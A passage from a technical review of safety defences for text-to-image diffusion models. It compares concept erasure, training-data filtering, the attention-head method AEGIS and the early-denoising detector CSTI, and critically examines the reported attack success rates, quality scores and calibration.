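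Xiang and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose the category from the prompt before generation. This worked well on the same 3,443 prompts, with a harmful rate of 12.3%, but on another collection the rate was 20.1%, compared with 15.7% for ordinary SLD and 9.8% for choosing the category at each step. They blame misread prompts and the inability to change the category as the image develops. Their own method is a small step towards tracing because it measures the model's current direction and acts on it. But the measurement only determines which harm to steer away from, so the method still steers a landscape away from whichever harmful category is nearest.

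### What ordinary images lose

Most of these methods appear to do little harm to ordinary pictures, but FID and the CLIP score are poor at detecting some kinds of harm. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that a picture can look realistic and broadly fit its prompt while showing the wrong number of vases or a beak of the wrong colour. They used TIFA, which checks a picture by asking questions about the objects, numbers, colours and relationships in the prompt.

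DES, one of the methods tested, retrains the text encoder. Its FID was slightly better than the original model's (16.23 against 17.23), and its CLIP score was one point lower. But its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, a relative drop of 6.2%, and on prompts about food the drop was 13.0%. Another method, AdvUnlearn, had a TIFA score of only 63.1.

Yousaf and colleagues traced the loss to the prompt embeddings. They measured how spread out the embeddings of harmless prompts are with

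S = (1/B) · Σ ‖z(i) − z̄‖²

where z(i) is the embedding of prompt i, z̄ is the average embedding and B is the number of prompts. DES reduced S to 0.80 of its original value, and AdvUnlearn to 0.72. When embeddings crowd together, the image model has less to go on in telling "two golden retrievers" from "three golden retrievers". Safety training also changed which prompts were nearest to each other. Within DES, the categories whose nearest neighbours changed most lost the most accuracy, with a correlation of −0.90.

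A correlation over a few categories could be a coincidence, but Yousaf and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss of detail. They added two penalties to DES's training, one for reducing the spread and one for disturbing the similarities between neighbouring prompts. The TIFA score rose to 75.4, close to the original 76.3, while attacks succeeded only 1.2% of the time on average. So the loss seems largely avoidable.

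ESD, SLD and TRCE do not change the text encoder, so the figures for DES do not directly apply to them. They could still have a similar loss despite their good CLIP scores, and Gandikota and colleagues' own tests with objects suggest that ESD does.

Safety scores can also mislead. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports that the usual classifiers often label an image as safe when the defence has reduced it to meaningless noise. It instead uses a vision-language model to sort images into four groups: safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and irrelevant to the prompt. Ruined images go in the fourth group, so they no longer count as successes.

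### Leaving unsafe pictures out of the training data

A model trained without unsafe pictures might have no unsafe concepts to erase. Schramowski and colleagues advised against removing all such pictures from the training data, because Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) uses what the model has learned about unsafe content to steer away from it. They nonetheless got their best results by using SLD on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data.

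The effect of filtering training data was hard to isolate because released models differ in many other ways. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model several times, changing only the data. A classifier flagged 96,000 (1.2%) of their 7.94 million starting pictures as unsafe. They removed the flagged pictures for one version and repeated them for others, then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them adversarial.

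| Flagged pictures in the training data | Unsafe output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The model trained without flagged pictures still produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time, so filtering out the original 1.2% prevented only about a fifth of the unsafe output. These rates mostly apply to people trying to get unsafe pictures. On the 1,000 safe prompts, every model's rate was around 1%.

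The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 flagged pictures into a set of only one million, unsafe output rose to 26.2%. A developer with a larger dataset therefore has to remove more pictures to get the same benefit.

Part of the remaining 16.6% comes from the text encoder, which had already learned from its own web data. The figure was 14.7% with the CLIP encoder and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained for safety. Some of the rest may come from unsafe pictures the classifier missed. A model may also assemble an unsafe scene from parts it learned in harmless pictures, a possibility Friedrich and colleagues leave to future research.

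In the study, filtering caused no measured loss of quality, but two of the three measures were FID and a CLIP score, so errors in counts and colours could have gone unnoticed. Changing the policy also takes more work with filtering than with erasure, because the developer has to retrain the whole model.

### Following a concept through the layers

TraceRouter does trace something, but not the forming image. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceRouter*, follow a named concept from one layer of the network to the next and then suppress the path it takes. They argue that a harmful concept spreads over many neurons in several layers, so that it can get around a defence that switches off a few neurons in one place. The method has four steps:

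1. **Find where the concept first appears.** For each layer, the program measures how strongly sensitive words attend to the nouns they describe, and subtracts the change in attention among the other words. The first layer where this score peaks is the starting point. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 it is layer 3.
2. **Find the neurons involved.** A sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a layer's activity as many features of which only a few are active at once, picks out features that respond more to sensitive prompts than to matched harmless ones. The program then works back to the neurons behind those features.
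3. **Follow the path.** The program sets those neurons to zero and measures how much each neuron in later layers changes. A neuron's influence score is this change multiplied by how often the neuron is active and how strongly.
4. **Suppress the path.** The program multiplies the activity of the high-scoring neurons by (1 − λ) and leaves all others alone.

Shi and colleagues describe the last step as severing the path, which would mean λ = 1, but they chose λ = 2, which multiplies the activity by −1 and so reverses it. On the nudity prompts in I2P, the defence rate (the share of prompts that did not produce an unsafe picture) was 92.8% at λ = 1 and 99.2% at λ = 2. At λ = 3 it rose only to 99.7%, while the CLIP score fell by two points.

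The 99.2% is a smaller improvement than it sounds, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 82.2% on the same prompts with no defence. On the harder P4D prompts, the rate rose from 1.3% to 74.8%, the best result among the methods compared, but about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. TRCE was not in that comparison, and its 2% attack success rate on P4D comes from a different set-up, so it is unclear which of the two is stronger.

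Two tests give good evidence that the path matters. Suppressing random neurons with similar activity instead of the path lowered the defence rate on I2P nudity to 68.7%, and amplifying the path lowered it to 72.2%. But the method depends heavily on starting in the right layer. When Shi and colleagues started from the layer with the highest score instead of the first peak, the rate was 63.69%, which made the model less safe than with no defence.

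TraceRouter finds its path in advance, from example prompts, and then suppresses the same neurons for every request. In Stable Diffusion, the path may lie entirely in the text encoder, which processes the prompt before image generation begins. Two details suggest this. The first step in finding the path measures attention between words, and Shi and colleagues note that models with the same text encoder can share the results. For a model with a different architecture, a developer has to train a new autoencoder and find the path again.

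## AEGIS: tracing unsafe meaning through attention heads

AEGIS, which Huang and colleagues at Fudan University and Alibaba published in July 2026, also starts by finding the parts of the network that carry an unsafe concept. TraceRouter suppresses those parts for every request, whereas AEGIS measures what they add to the image at each denoising step and counteracts it only if it resembles a stored unsafe example. Huang and colleagues designed AEGIS for visual synonyms, which they think defences built around named concepts miss.

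### What counts as a visual synonym

Huang and colleagues define a visual synonym by its relation to a prohibited prompt and a harmless control, here "a bloody crime" and "spilled blue paint". In the text encoder, "spilled red paint" has to be closer to the control than to the prohibited prompt:

cos(E(red paint), E(blue paint)) − cos(E(red paint), E(bloody crime)) ≥ δ

Here E is the prompt's embedding, cos is cosine similarity, and δ is a positive margin. If the two similarities had the invented values 0.9 and 0.5, their difference would be 0.4, and the prompt would qualify for any δ up to 0.4.

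The finished picture has to reverse this relation, so that the red paint looks more like the bloody crime than like the blue paint. Huang and colleagues give no formula for this condition. In their tests, they use an automatic classifier to identify unsafe pictures.

The text condition makes the definition depend on the encoder, so a prompt could be a visual synonym for one model and not for another.

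### How the forming image approaches the anchor

If the prompt looks harmless and the picture does not, the unsafe content must appear somewhere in between. To find out where, Huang and colleagues chose one anchor for each concept: "A photo of a bloody violent scene" for violence and "A photo of a nude person" for nudity. They generated a picture from the anchor and recorded the output of each layer at each denoising step. They then did the same for other prompts and calculated

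S(l, t) = cos(h(l, t, prompt), h(l, t, anchor))

where h is the output of layer l at step t. A value near 1 means that the layer is doing almost the same thing for both prompts.

They plotted the result on a relative scale, where 0 is the average for harmless prompts and 1 is the average for explicit unsafe prompts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at an early step the harmless prompts average 0.30, the explicit ones 0.70 and the synonyms 0.34. The synonyms' relative position is then (0.34 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.1. If the synonyms later reach 0.58 and the other two averages don't change, their position rises to 0.7.

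In the experiment, the synonyms were nearly indistinguishable from harmless prompts early in denoising. At intermediate steps, they moved away from the harmless prompts and towards the explicit ones. Huang and colleagues call this movement towards the anchor dynamic semantic convergence, and say it is delayed for visual synonyms. A check that runs only in the first few steps would probably miss them, much as a prompt filter does.

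The relative scale shows where the synonyms lie between two averages, but not how far apart those averages are or how much individual prompts vary. An average can converge clearly while many individual prompts remain hard to classify.

### Finding the heads

A layer that resembles the anchor is not necessarily dealing with anything unsafe, because harmless pictures can share colours and textures with a violent one. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for the layers and steps at which the similarity separates unsafe prompts from harmless ones. They used logistic regression, which adds up the similarities with a weight η for each and turns the total into ŷ, the estimated probability that the prompt is unsafe. The program chooses the weights that minimise

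−Σ [y · log ŷ + (1 − y) · log(1 − ŷ)] + λ · Σ |η|

where y is 1 for an unsafe prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The first sum is large when the estimates are wrong. The second is the Lasso penalty, which charges for every weight that is not zero, so the regression keeps a measurement only if it improves the estimates enough to pay for itself.

The researchers fitted this regression separately to visual synonyms and to explicit prompts from I2P. Explicit prompts left strong traces in early layers, early in denoising. The weights for synonyms were concentrated in deep cross-attention layers, which feed information from the prompt into the image. This fits the delayed convergence, since "blood" points to the harmful image from the start, while "red paint" does so only through the scene it helps to build.

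Huang and colleagues kept the 5% of layers with the largest total weights, then repeated the procedure for the attention heads inside the critical attention layers. This time the program compared each head's contribution, v, with the same head's contribution for the anchor, a. About 10% of the heads, which they call semantic-injecting heads, accounted for nearly 70% of the total weight.

The 70% is a share of the regression's weight, not of the harm. The Lasso penalty is designed to favour sparse answers, so when two heads respond in much the same way, it tends to keep one and discard the other, even if both help to draw the blood. The sample was also small, with 60 synonym prompts and 60 harmless prompts for each concept. At 50 steps, just three layers yield more measurements per prompt than there are prompts.

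Peak activations give better evidence that the heads respond to unsafe content. Huang and colleagues took the five highest-ranked heads and five random ones, and for each head collected the 20 pictures in which it came closest to the anchor. The table shows how many of the 100 pictures in each group were unsafe.

| Prompts mixed with harmless ones | Five top heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|
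| Violence synonyms | 96 | 19 |
| Nudity synonyms | 100 | 9 |
| Explicit violence | 100 | 56 |
| Explicit nudity | 100 | 63 |

The heads were chosen using only synonyms, so their perfect score on explicit prompts suggests that they respond to unsafe content rather than to one style of wording. The random heads did much better on explicit prompts than on synonyms, which is consistent with the finding that explicit prompts leave traces throughout the network. Attention maps also showed that two top heads for each concept attended mostly to the blood or bare skin, while random heads attended to the background.

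Other research supports the idea that single heads can control visible features. *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) describes experiments that disturb one head at a time and use the resulting difference to guide the image. Some heads strengthened darkness, shadow, colour or geometric shapes, and using several together combined their effects, but only some heads had effects that a person could name. Park and colleagues also scored heads by their importance to a visual concept. If a head that matters for violence also helps draw harmless things, switching it off for every request would damage other pictures. This is a reason to act on it only when an image calls for it.

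### Pushing the image away from the anchor

During generation, AEGIS compares each selected head's output with the anchor and replaces it by

v_new = v − α · ω · |v| · â

ω = min(1, max(0, cos(v, a) / β))

Here |v| is the length of the head's output, â is the anchor's direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. The gate, ω, is zero if the output points away from the anchor. It grows with their cosine similarity and reaches its maximum of 1 when that similarity equals β.

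For violence, Huang and colleagues set α to 4.5 and β to 0.01. The activations in this example are invented and have only two numbers each, with the anchor's direction at (1, 0):

- **Unsafe activation:** v = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with the anchor. That is far above β, so ω = 1, and the new output is (0.6 − 4.5, 0.8) = (−3.9, 0.8).
- **Harmless activation:** v = (−0.28, 0.96) has a cosine of −0.28, so ω = 0 and the output does not change.

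A milder method would subtract only the part of v that lies along the anchor, which would turn the unsafe activation into (0, 0.8). Huang and colleagues found this kind of correction too weak, because the rest of the network can bring the harmful concept back. AEGIS instead reverses the head's contribution and makes it about four times as long.

At β = 0.01, the gate is close to an on-off switch that depends on whether the activation is less than 90° from the anchor. Only cosines between 0 and 0.01 get a partial correction, so a harmless activation of (0.02, 1.00) would get the full push and become (−4.48, 1.00). Huang and colleagues nevertheless say the gate applies only "subtle corrections" when a harmless image, such as one of a Bloody Mary cocktail, happens to share some features with the anchor. They chose the low value deliberately, because unsafe content came through when they raised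 β towards 1. AEGIS still counts as tracing, since the push depends on what the heads are doing in the current image, but it protects harmless images only if their activations point away from the anchor or are almost at right angles to it.

The paper is also unclear about what the heads' outputs are compared with. In the search for heads, the anchor has its own partly formed picture. In the pseudocode for generation, the program gives each selected head the anchor prompt and the user's current latent, to compute what the head would add if the user had requested a violent scene at this point. According to a comment in the pseudocode, the program can store the anchor vector and reuse it for other pictures. Reusing a stored vector takes less computation, but it is a different comparison because the vector cannot reflect the current latent.

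### Results against sixteen other defences

Huang and colleagues compared AEGIS with 16 other defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested 89 nudity synonyms and 121 violence synonyms that they had not used to choose the heads. They also tested explicit prompts from I2P and adversarial prompts from two other collections, including Ring-A-Bell. The table shows attack success rates for AEGIS and eight of the other defences.

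| Defence | I2P nudity | Ring-A-Bell nudity | Nudity synonyms | Violence synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94% | 98% | 65% |
| ESD-u | 39% | 96% | 80% | 30% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 24% | 82% | 55% | 5% |
| SafeCLIP | 26% | 65% | 49% | 5% |
| SAFREE | 13% | 77% | 44% | 8% |
| Receler | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| AdvUnlearn | 3% | 1% | 17% | 23% |
| CAD | 4% | 6% | 12% | 12% |
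| ConceptPrune | 3% | 19% | 11% | not tested |
| AEGIS | 2% | 9% | 3% | 0% |

ESD-u is the version of ESD that retrains the layers outside cross-attention. Receler attaches a small erasing module to the model, and AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder to withstand adversarial prompts. ConceptPrune switches off neurons linked to a concept, and CAD does the same with attention heads.

AEGIS did best on both sets of synonyms, but its lead varied widely. On nudity synonyms, it cut the success rate from 98% to 3%, compared with 80% for ESD-u and 11% for ConceptPrune. Each prompt produced one picture, so 3% is three pictures and 11% is ten. On violence synonyms, AEGIS cut the rate to zero, while SafeCLIP and the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion each cut it to 5%, or six pictures.

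On Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, AdvUnlearn, Receler and CAD all did better than AEGIS. There are only 95 of these prompts, so the difference between CAD and AEGIS is about three pictures. The gap between AdvUnlearn's 1% and AEGIS's 9% is harder to attribute to chance.

CAD is the most informative comparison because it also works on attention heads, but it suppresses the same ones regardless of the current image. AEGIS let through fewer synonyms than CAD, as one would expect if measuring the image helps. However, the difference could also come from how the two systems choose their heads, since AEGIS used synonyms to choose them and CAD did not.

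This comparison leaves out two strong blocking methods. TRCE, which nearly eliminated nudity on the sexual prompts in I2P, is not among the 16, and DES, which retrains the text encoder, appears only in the tests on a newer model. Yousaf and colleagues found that attacks on DES succeeded 1.0% of the time on average across five collections of sexual prompts, compared with 67.6% for undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4. None of these collections was a set of visual synonyms, so it is unclear whether either method would do as well on those.

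### What the classifiers counted

The nudity results depend heavily on Huang and colleagues' broad definition of nudity, which includes exposed bellies, feet and armpits. They also publish the number of detections for each body part, and the results on nudity synonyms look different when these three are counted separately from the more explicit parts.

| Defence | Genitals, breasts and buttocks | Bellies, feet and armpits |
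|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 130 |
| ESD-u | 67 | 72 |
| CAD | 8 | 7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 6 | 20 |
| Receler | 5 | 15 |
| ConceptPrune | 4 | 11 |
| AEGIS | 4 | 1 |

These numbers count detections, not pictures, and one picture can have several. ConceptPrune and AEGIS are level on the explicit parts, with Receler and AdvUnlearn just behind. Most of AEGIS's advantage over them on this test comes from bellies, feet and armpits. On I2P, AdvUnlearn had two explicit detections and AEGIS had five. An operator who wanted people in pictures to be fully dressed would prefer AEGIS, but these numbers give little reason to choose between the five defences if the only aim is to prevent explicit nudity. The gap between AEGIS and ESD-u remains large on either count.

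Both classifiers also make many mistakes. *UnsafeBench* (2024) tested them on AI-generated pictures and reported F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe with the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. The violence classifier that Huang and colleagues use scored 0.533 on violent pictures, and NudeNet scored 0.596 on sexual ones. GPT-4V, a general model that can describe pictures, scored 0.712 on violent pictures and 0.827 on sexual ones.

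AEGIS's 0% on violence synonyms therefore means that a fairly weak classifier found no violence in 121 pictures, some of which could still be violent. The same classifier judged every defence, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the 0% figure. But a defence could also score better by changing a picture's style without removing its unsafe content. *UnsafeBench* found that NudeNet often missed nudity in artistic pictures. It also redrew unsafe photographs in the style of oil paintings, and the stronger the style, the fewer of them NudeNet and two other classifiers recognised.

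### Are defences with a list really blind?

Research on concept erasure partly supports Huang and colleagues. *EMMA* (2025) tested five erasure methods and found that none fully removes a concept, because erased concepts often come back when a prompt describes them without naming them. It recommends erasing the concept's representation in the latent space instead of particular words. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) links this problem to how closely the model ties concepts together. A prompt describing an erased concept's usual surroundings can bring it back, and stronger suppression also damages neighbouring concepts.

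Huang and colleagues' results are more mixed than their argument suggests. Several blocking methods do seem to miss most nudity synonyms. Besides ESD-u, the weak setting of Safe Latent Diffusion left a success rate of 78%, and an erasure method called Forget-Me-Not left 83%. But ConceptPrune, CAD, AdvUnlearn and Receler all brought the rate down from 98% to 20% or less, and on violence several methods came within a few pictures of AEGIS. These defences start from a named concept, not from indirect wordings such as "red paint", and still stop most of the indirect requests for it.

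This makes sense for a method that changes how the model draws. ConceptPrune removes neurons that help produce nudity, so they are missing whatever words the user chooses. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) provides independent evidence that the approach is robust. It compared several erasure methods on I2P and two collections of adversarial prompts, and the prompts had the lowest success rates for nudity against ConceptPrune. Safe Latent Diffusion also responds to more than the prompt's wording, since it recalculates the unsafe direction from the current latent at each step. The criticism of blindness applies best to filters that check wording. Huang and colleagues tested only one of these, SafeGuider, which also modifies the embedding. Prompts still succeeded against it at a rate of 37% with nudity synonyms and 11% with violence synonyms.

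The two studies differ on SAeUron, which suppresses features that a sparse autoencoder has linked to a concept. *Concept Acupuncturist* puts it among the more robust methods, but Huang and colleagues found that 58% to 70% of adversarial and synonym prompts for nudity got past it. They ran the rival methods at default settings, so some could probably do better with tuning.

Another reason for doubt is that AEGIS's heads were chosen partly using synonym prompts, an advantage the other methods lacked. Huang and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training some of the other methods on synonyms. The table shows the results for nudity.

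| Defence | Success rate on synonyms | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, before | 79.8% | 30.58 | 69.41 |
| ESD, trained on synonyms | 0.0% | 29.56 | 70.45 |
| AdvUnlearn, before | 17.0% | 28.80 | 77.37 |
| AdvUnlearn, trained on synonyms | 0.0% | 29.59 | 70.24 |
| ConceptPrune, before | 11.2% | 30.63 | 72.25 |
| ConceptPrune, trained on synonyms | 6.7% | 29.85 | 82.87 |
| AEGIS | 3.4% | 30.21 | 68.99 |

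ESD went from letting through four fifths of the synonyms to letting through none, so its earlier failure had more to do with its training examples than with any limit on what erasure can do. Huang and colleagues emphasise what the extra training cost in quality. ConceptPrune did pay heavily and ESD lost about a point of CLIP score, but AdvUnlearn improved on both quality measures. (The table's violence results for AdvUnlearn after training repeat ConceptPrune's nudity results digit for digit, and 6.74% is not a possible rate with 121 prompts, so they are probably a copying error.)

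The remaining argument for tracing is about precision. Huang and colleagues show examples of the retrained methods producing overcautious or distorted versions of harmless pictures that resemble unsafe ones. A defence that learns to suppress everything that looks like blood may also suppress tomatoes.

### Harmless pictures that look unsafe

AEGIS changed the usual quality scores very little on ordinary captions. Undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a CLIP score of 30.85 and an FID of 68.58, compared with 30.66 and 66.70 for AEGIS with the violence anchor, and 30.21 and 68.99 with the nudity anchor. CAD did slightly better than AEGIS on both measures for nudity, so there is no sign that suppressing heads permanently harms ordinary images more than suppressing them on demand.

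These scores can miss a lot. In Huang and colleagues' tests, SafeCLIP had a better FID than the undefended model. But Yousaf and colleagues found that SafeCLIP's FID nearly doubled, from 17.23 to 33.40, and that its pictures were 21.2% less accurate on checks of objects, numbers and colours. Differences in set-up may explain the conflicting FID results. No similar check of AEGIS exists, so its effect on details such as the number of dogs in a picture is unknown.

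Huang and colleagues did test harmless lookalikes directly. Their prompts included a chef chopping tomatoes, with a knife and red juice in view, and a shop mannequin in beige shapewear. On these prompts the CLIP scores were:

| Defence | Violence lookalikes | Nudity lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.26 | 33.12 |
| SafeCLIP | 32.44 | 33.07 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 30.72 | 32.90 |
| SAFREE | 30.56 | 32.56 |
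| CAD | 31.92 | 30.73 |
| AEGIS | 34.77 | 35.32 |

The blocking methods that did well on violence synonyms lost between 0.8 and 2.7 points on the violence lookalikes. One would expect this pattern from over-blocking, and it is the paper's most direct support for tracing, but the evidence is thin because each concept had only five prompts. AEGIS scored 1.5 and 2.2 points higher than the undefended model on the two concepts. Pushing attention heads away from an anchor should at best leave a harmless picture unchanged, so gains of that size suggest that five prompts are too few for a reliable average. A few hundred lookalikes would settle the matter better than any of the larger tests in the paper.

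The separate quality scores for the two anchors also suggest that Huang and colleagues ran one anchor at a time, but an operator would want to prevent nudity and violence together. Safe Latent Diffusion became much weaker when it steered away from several harms at once, and AEGIS might also weaken wherever two concepts share heads.

### Newer models

The heads differ between models, so Huang and colleagues searched for them again in each one. Results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 were similar, with success rates falling from 54% to 2% on nudity synonyms and from 51% to 4% on violence synonyms.

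AEGIS was less effective on FLUX.1, which uses a transformer instead of the older network design and processes text and image jointly in its attention layers, without separate cross-attention. It reduced the attack success rate from 85.4% to 39.7% on nudity synonyms, from 57.9% to 26.3% on violence synonyms, and from 86.3% to 47.8% on Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts. This was the best result of the five defences compared. A plain negative prompt, which tells the model what to avoid, left the rate at 67.2% for nudity synonyms and 43.0% for violence synonyms, and worsened FID far more. Still, 39.7% on nudity synonyms is much higher than the 3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Perhaps the relevant information is spread over more heads in FLUX.1, or passes through parts of the network that AEGIS does not act on.

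Some of the FLUX.1 figures should be read with caution. The paper reports an undefended rate of 86.32% on Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts, but no whole number of the 235 prompts gives that percentage, and it is identical to the nudity figure. Two weak defences scored about 38% on the same prompts, so the true undefended rate was probably much lower than 86%, which would make AEGIS's reduction to 12.3% smaller than it looks. For nudity, nearly all the rates with a defence are multiples of 1/67, while the undefended rate on synonyms corresponds to 76 of 89 prompts, so the defended and undefended models may have received different prompts. Comparisons between defences are probably more reliable than comparisons with the undefended model.

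### Informed attackers and running cost

Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who know which heads AEGIS monitors and adjust their prompts to avoid activating them. The adjusted prompts reduced the response in those heads, but the attack success rate stayed near zero at every setting tested. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that generating an unsafe picture requires those heads. The prompts may instead have drifted too far from the original request, since their distance from it rose sharply as the evasion improved. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the test covers only one type of attack and was run by the people who built the defence.

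AEGIS increased the time to make a picture by 28%, from 3.11 to 3.99 seconds, on a high-end consumer graphics card. Safe Latent Diffusion took 4.39 seconds, SAFREE 4.43 and SAeUron 11.60. Erasure methods that only change the weights should add almost no time per picture, but the model has to be retrained or edited beforehand. AEGIS leaves the image model's weights unchanged, and its regression takes seconds to fit. The developer first has to generate pictures from the 120 example prompts and record the network's activity at every step, and repeat this for each new concept and each new model.

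## CSTI: detecting an unsafe request early in denoising

AEGIS lets every request run to the end and tries to correct the picture during generation. Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, instead stops requests that look unsafe. It takes readings at updates 5, 10 and 15 of 50 and decides once, at 30% progress. If it stops a request, the user gets no picture. Otherwise generation continues exactly as it would have without the detector, so CSTI cannot distort a picture it lets through.

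### The signal

Classifier-free guidance already runs the denoiser with and without the prompt at every step. CSTI records the activations of one intermediate block during both runs and subtracts them:

D = H(prompt) − H(no prompt)

Both runs start from the same latent, so any difference comes from the prompt. The block has many channels, and each channel has one value for every position in the latent. CSTI reduces each channel to two numbers:

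mean = average of D over all positions

RMS = √(average of D² over all positions)

The RMS, or root mean square, gives the size of the change regardless of its sign. Suppose the prompt changes a channel by 0.4, −0.4, 0.4 and −0.4 at four positions. The mean is 0 and the RMS is 0.4. If the change were 0.4 at all four positions, both numbers would be 0.4. The first case would look like no change if CSTI used only the mean, and the two cases would look identical if it used only the RMS. With both numbers, CSTI caught 94.5% of unsafe requests at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 85.9% for the mean alone and 82.6% for the RMS alone.

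A block with 1,280 channels produces 7,680 numbers over the three readings. The program rescales these and reduces them to 128 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the examples vary most. A logistic regression then turns the 128 numbers into a risk score. More complicated classifiers, including a small neural network, did slightly worse on average.

The choice of layer matters more than the choice of classifier. On the model Z-Image, a detector reading the first layer caught 42.4% of violent requests, and one reading layer 14 caught 95.5%. Li and colleagues use layer 14. If they chose it by looking at the test prompts, the main results slightly overstate the detector's performance.

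### What earlier detectors read

Three earlier systems also watch the denoising steps and stop unsafe requests, but each reads something different.

IGD (In-Generation Detection) detects unsafe requests from the predicted noise at step 5 of 50. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, trained a small neural network on the noise from 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 captions of ordinary photographs. Its accuracy averaged 92.5% over ordinary and adversarial unsafe prompts. On the ordinary unsafe prompts, accuracy was 91.0% at step 5, fell to 80.8% at step 15 and rose to 90.3% at step 50. This dip is odd if the network is recognising the picture, which becomes steadily clearer. The network may partly have learned to tell photo captions from the prompts people write for image generators. That cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy was still 89.7% in a test that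 used unsafe prompts from the web forum 4chan, selected for having sentence structures similar to those of photo captions.

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2025) checks the image model's features at denoising step 10. It reuses the model's cross-attention weights to measure how strongly each region matches words such as "violence" and "sexual". A small trained network then turns these matches into a probability for each of seven kinds of harm. Wukong's AUC was 0.955 on the paper's own test prompts and 0.877 on I2P. The abstract describes its accuracy as comparable to that of image filters, but the experiments compare it only with text filters. Wukong requires the older U-Net design of Stable Diffusion, and the paper leaves transformer models to future work.

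In *FlowGuard*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) turn the half-formed latent into a rough picture and classify that. Running the real decoder at several steps would be slow, so they replace it with a linear approximation, x = Wz + b, which produces a blurry 128-by-128-pixel image. They report that 100 pairs of latents and pictures are enough to fit one. A filter then removes fine detail, including much of the noise, and an image classifier labels the result safe or unsafe. Each image model needs its own W and b, but all share one classifier. At step 20, FlowGuard's F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.90 on five image models used in training and between 0.74 and 0.88 on four others. On two of those four, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, it missed about a third of the unsafe pictures.

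### Calibration on safe examples

A risk score is useful only with a threshold, and the wrong threshold could stop a large share of harmless requests. CSTI sets it using harmless prompts that played no part in training. The program scores each of these calibration prompts, then computes for every new request

p = (1 + number of safe scores at least as high) / (number of safe scores + 1)

and stops the request if p is at or below a chosen level α. Li and colleagues used 200 calibration prompts and α = 0.075. If 14 safe scores are at least as high as the new one, p = 15/201 = 0.0746 and the request stops. If 15 are, p = 16/201 = 0.0796 and it continues. In other words, a request has to score higher than the 15th-highest safe prompt. Despite its name, p is not the probability that the request is harmless.

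The rule comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns scores into decisions with a known error rate. If a new harmless request is drawn from the same population as the 200 calibration prompts, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top 15 is 15/201, or about 7.5%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the general form of this guarantee. The guarantee limits only false alarms, so it would hold even if the risk score could not distinguish unsafe requests from harmless ones.

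Bates, Candès and colleagues point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that the guarantee also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, so an operator who calibrates once with an unlucky set can have a higher error rate indefinitely. With 200 prompts and this value of α, the long-run false-positive rate would fall between about 4% and 11% for 95% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter rule whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but it can catch fewer true outliers.

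In Li and colleagues' tests, the calibrated detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts on average, well under the limit. Versions that used only one reading flagged 15.9% at update 5, 13.5% at update 10 and 10.4% at update 15. The guarantee covers those versions too, because it does not depend on how good the score is. An unlucky calibration set could explain 10.4%, but is unlikely to explain 15.9%. The harmless prompts used for calibration probably differed from those used for testing, and an operator's real traffic would differ more. Recalibrating on thousands of harmless requests from the service itself would be sensible.

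### Results at a 5% false-positive rate

Li and colleagues tested five image models: Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, XL and 3.5 Medium, and Z-Image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Z-Image are transformers. For each model, they trained one detector for nudity and one for violence, each on 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless examples, with no adversarial prompts. They used six test collections for nudity and two for violence. For this comparison, they held every detector to the same 5% false-positive rate instead of using the calibrated threshold.

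The table shows the share of unsafe requests caught, with nudity and violence counting equally.

| Image model | Text classifier | GuardT2I | Wukong | IGD | CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 25.0% | 40.0% | 84.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 25.0% | 39.9% | 86.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 25.0% | 40.7% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 25.0% | 41.8% | 77.6% | 75.9% | 92.4% |
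| Z-Image | 25.0% | 40.3% | 76.2% | 79.8% | 95.8% |

CSTI had the best result in 37 of the 40 combinations of model and collection. The best results in the other three came from IGD, Wukong and the detection part of DAG, a system that looks for harmful regions in cross-attention maps. CSTI's worst result was 78.4%, on adversarial nudity prompts from the MMA-Diffusion collection with Stable Diffusion 3.5. It was also relatively weak on the violent prompts in I2P, where it caught 83% to 86% on the four Stable Diffusion models and 92% on Z-Image.

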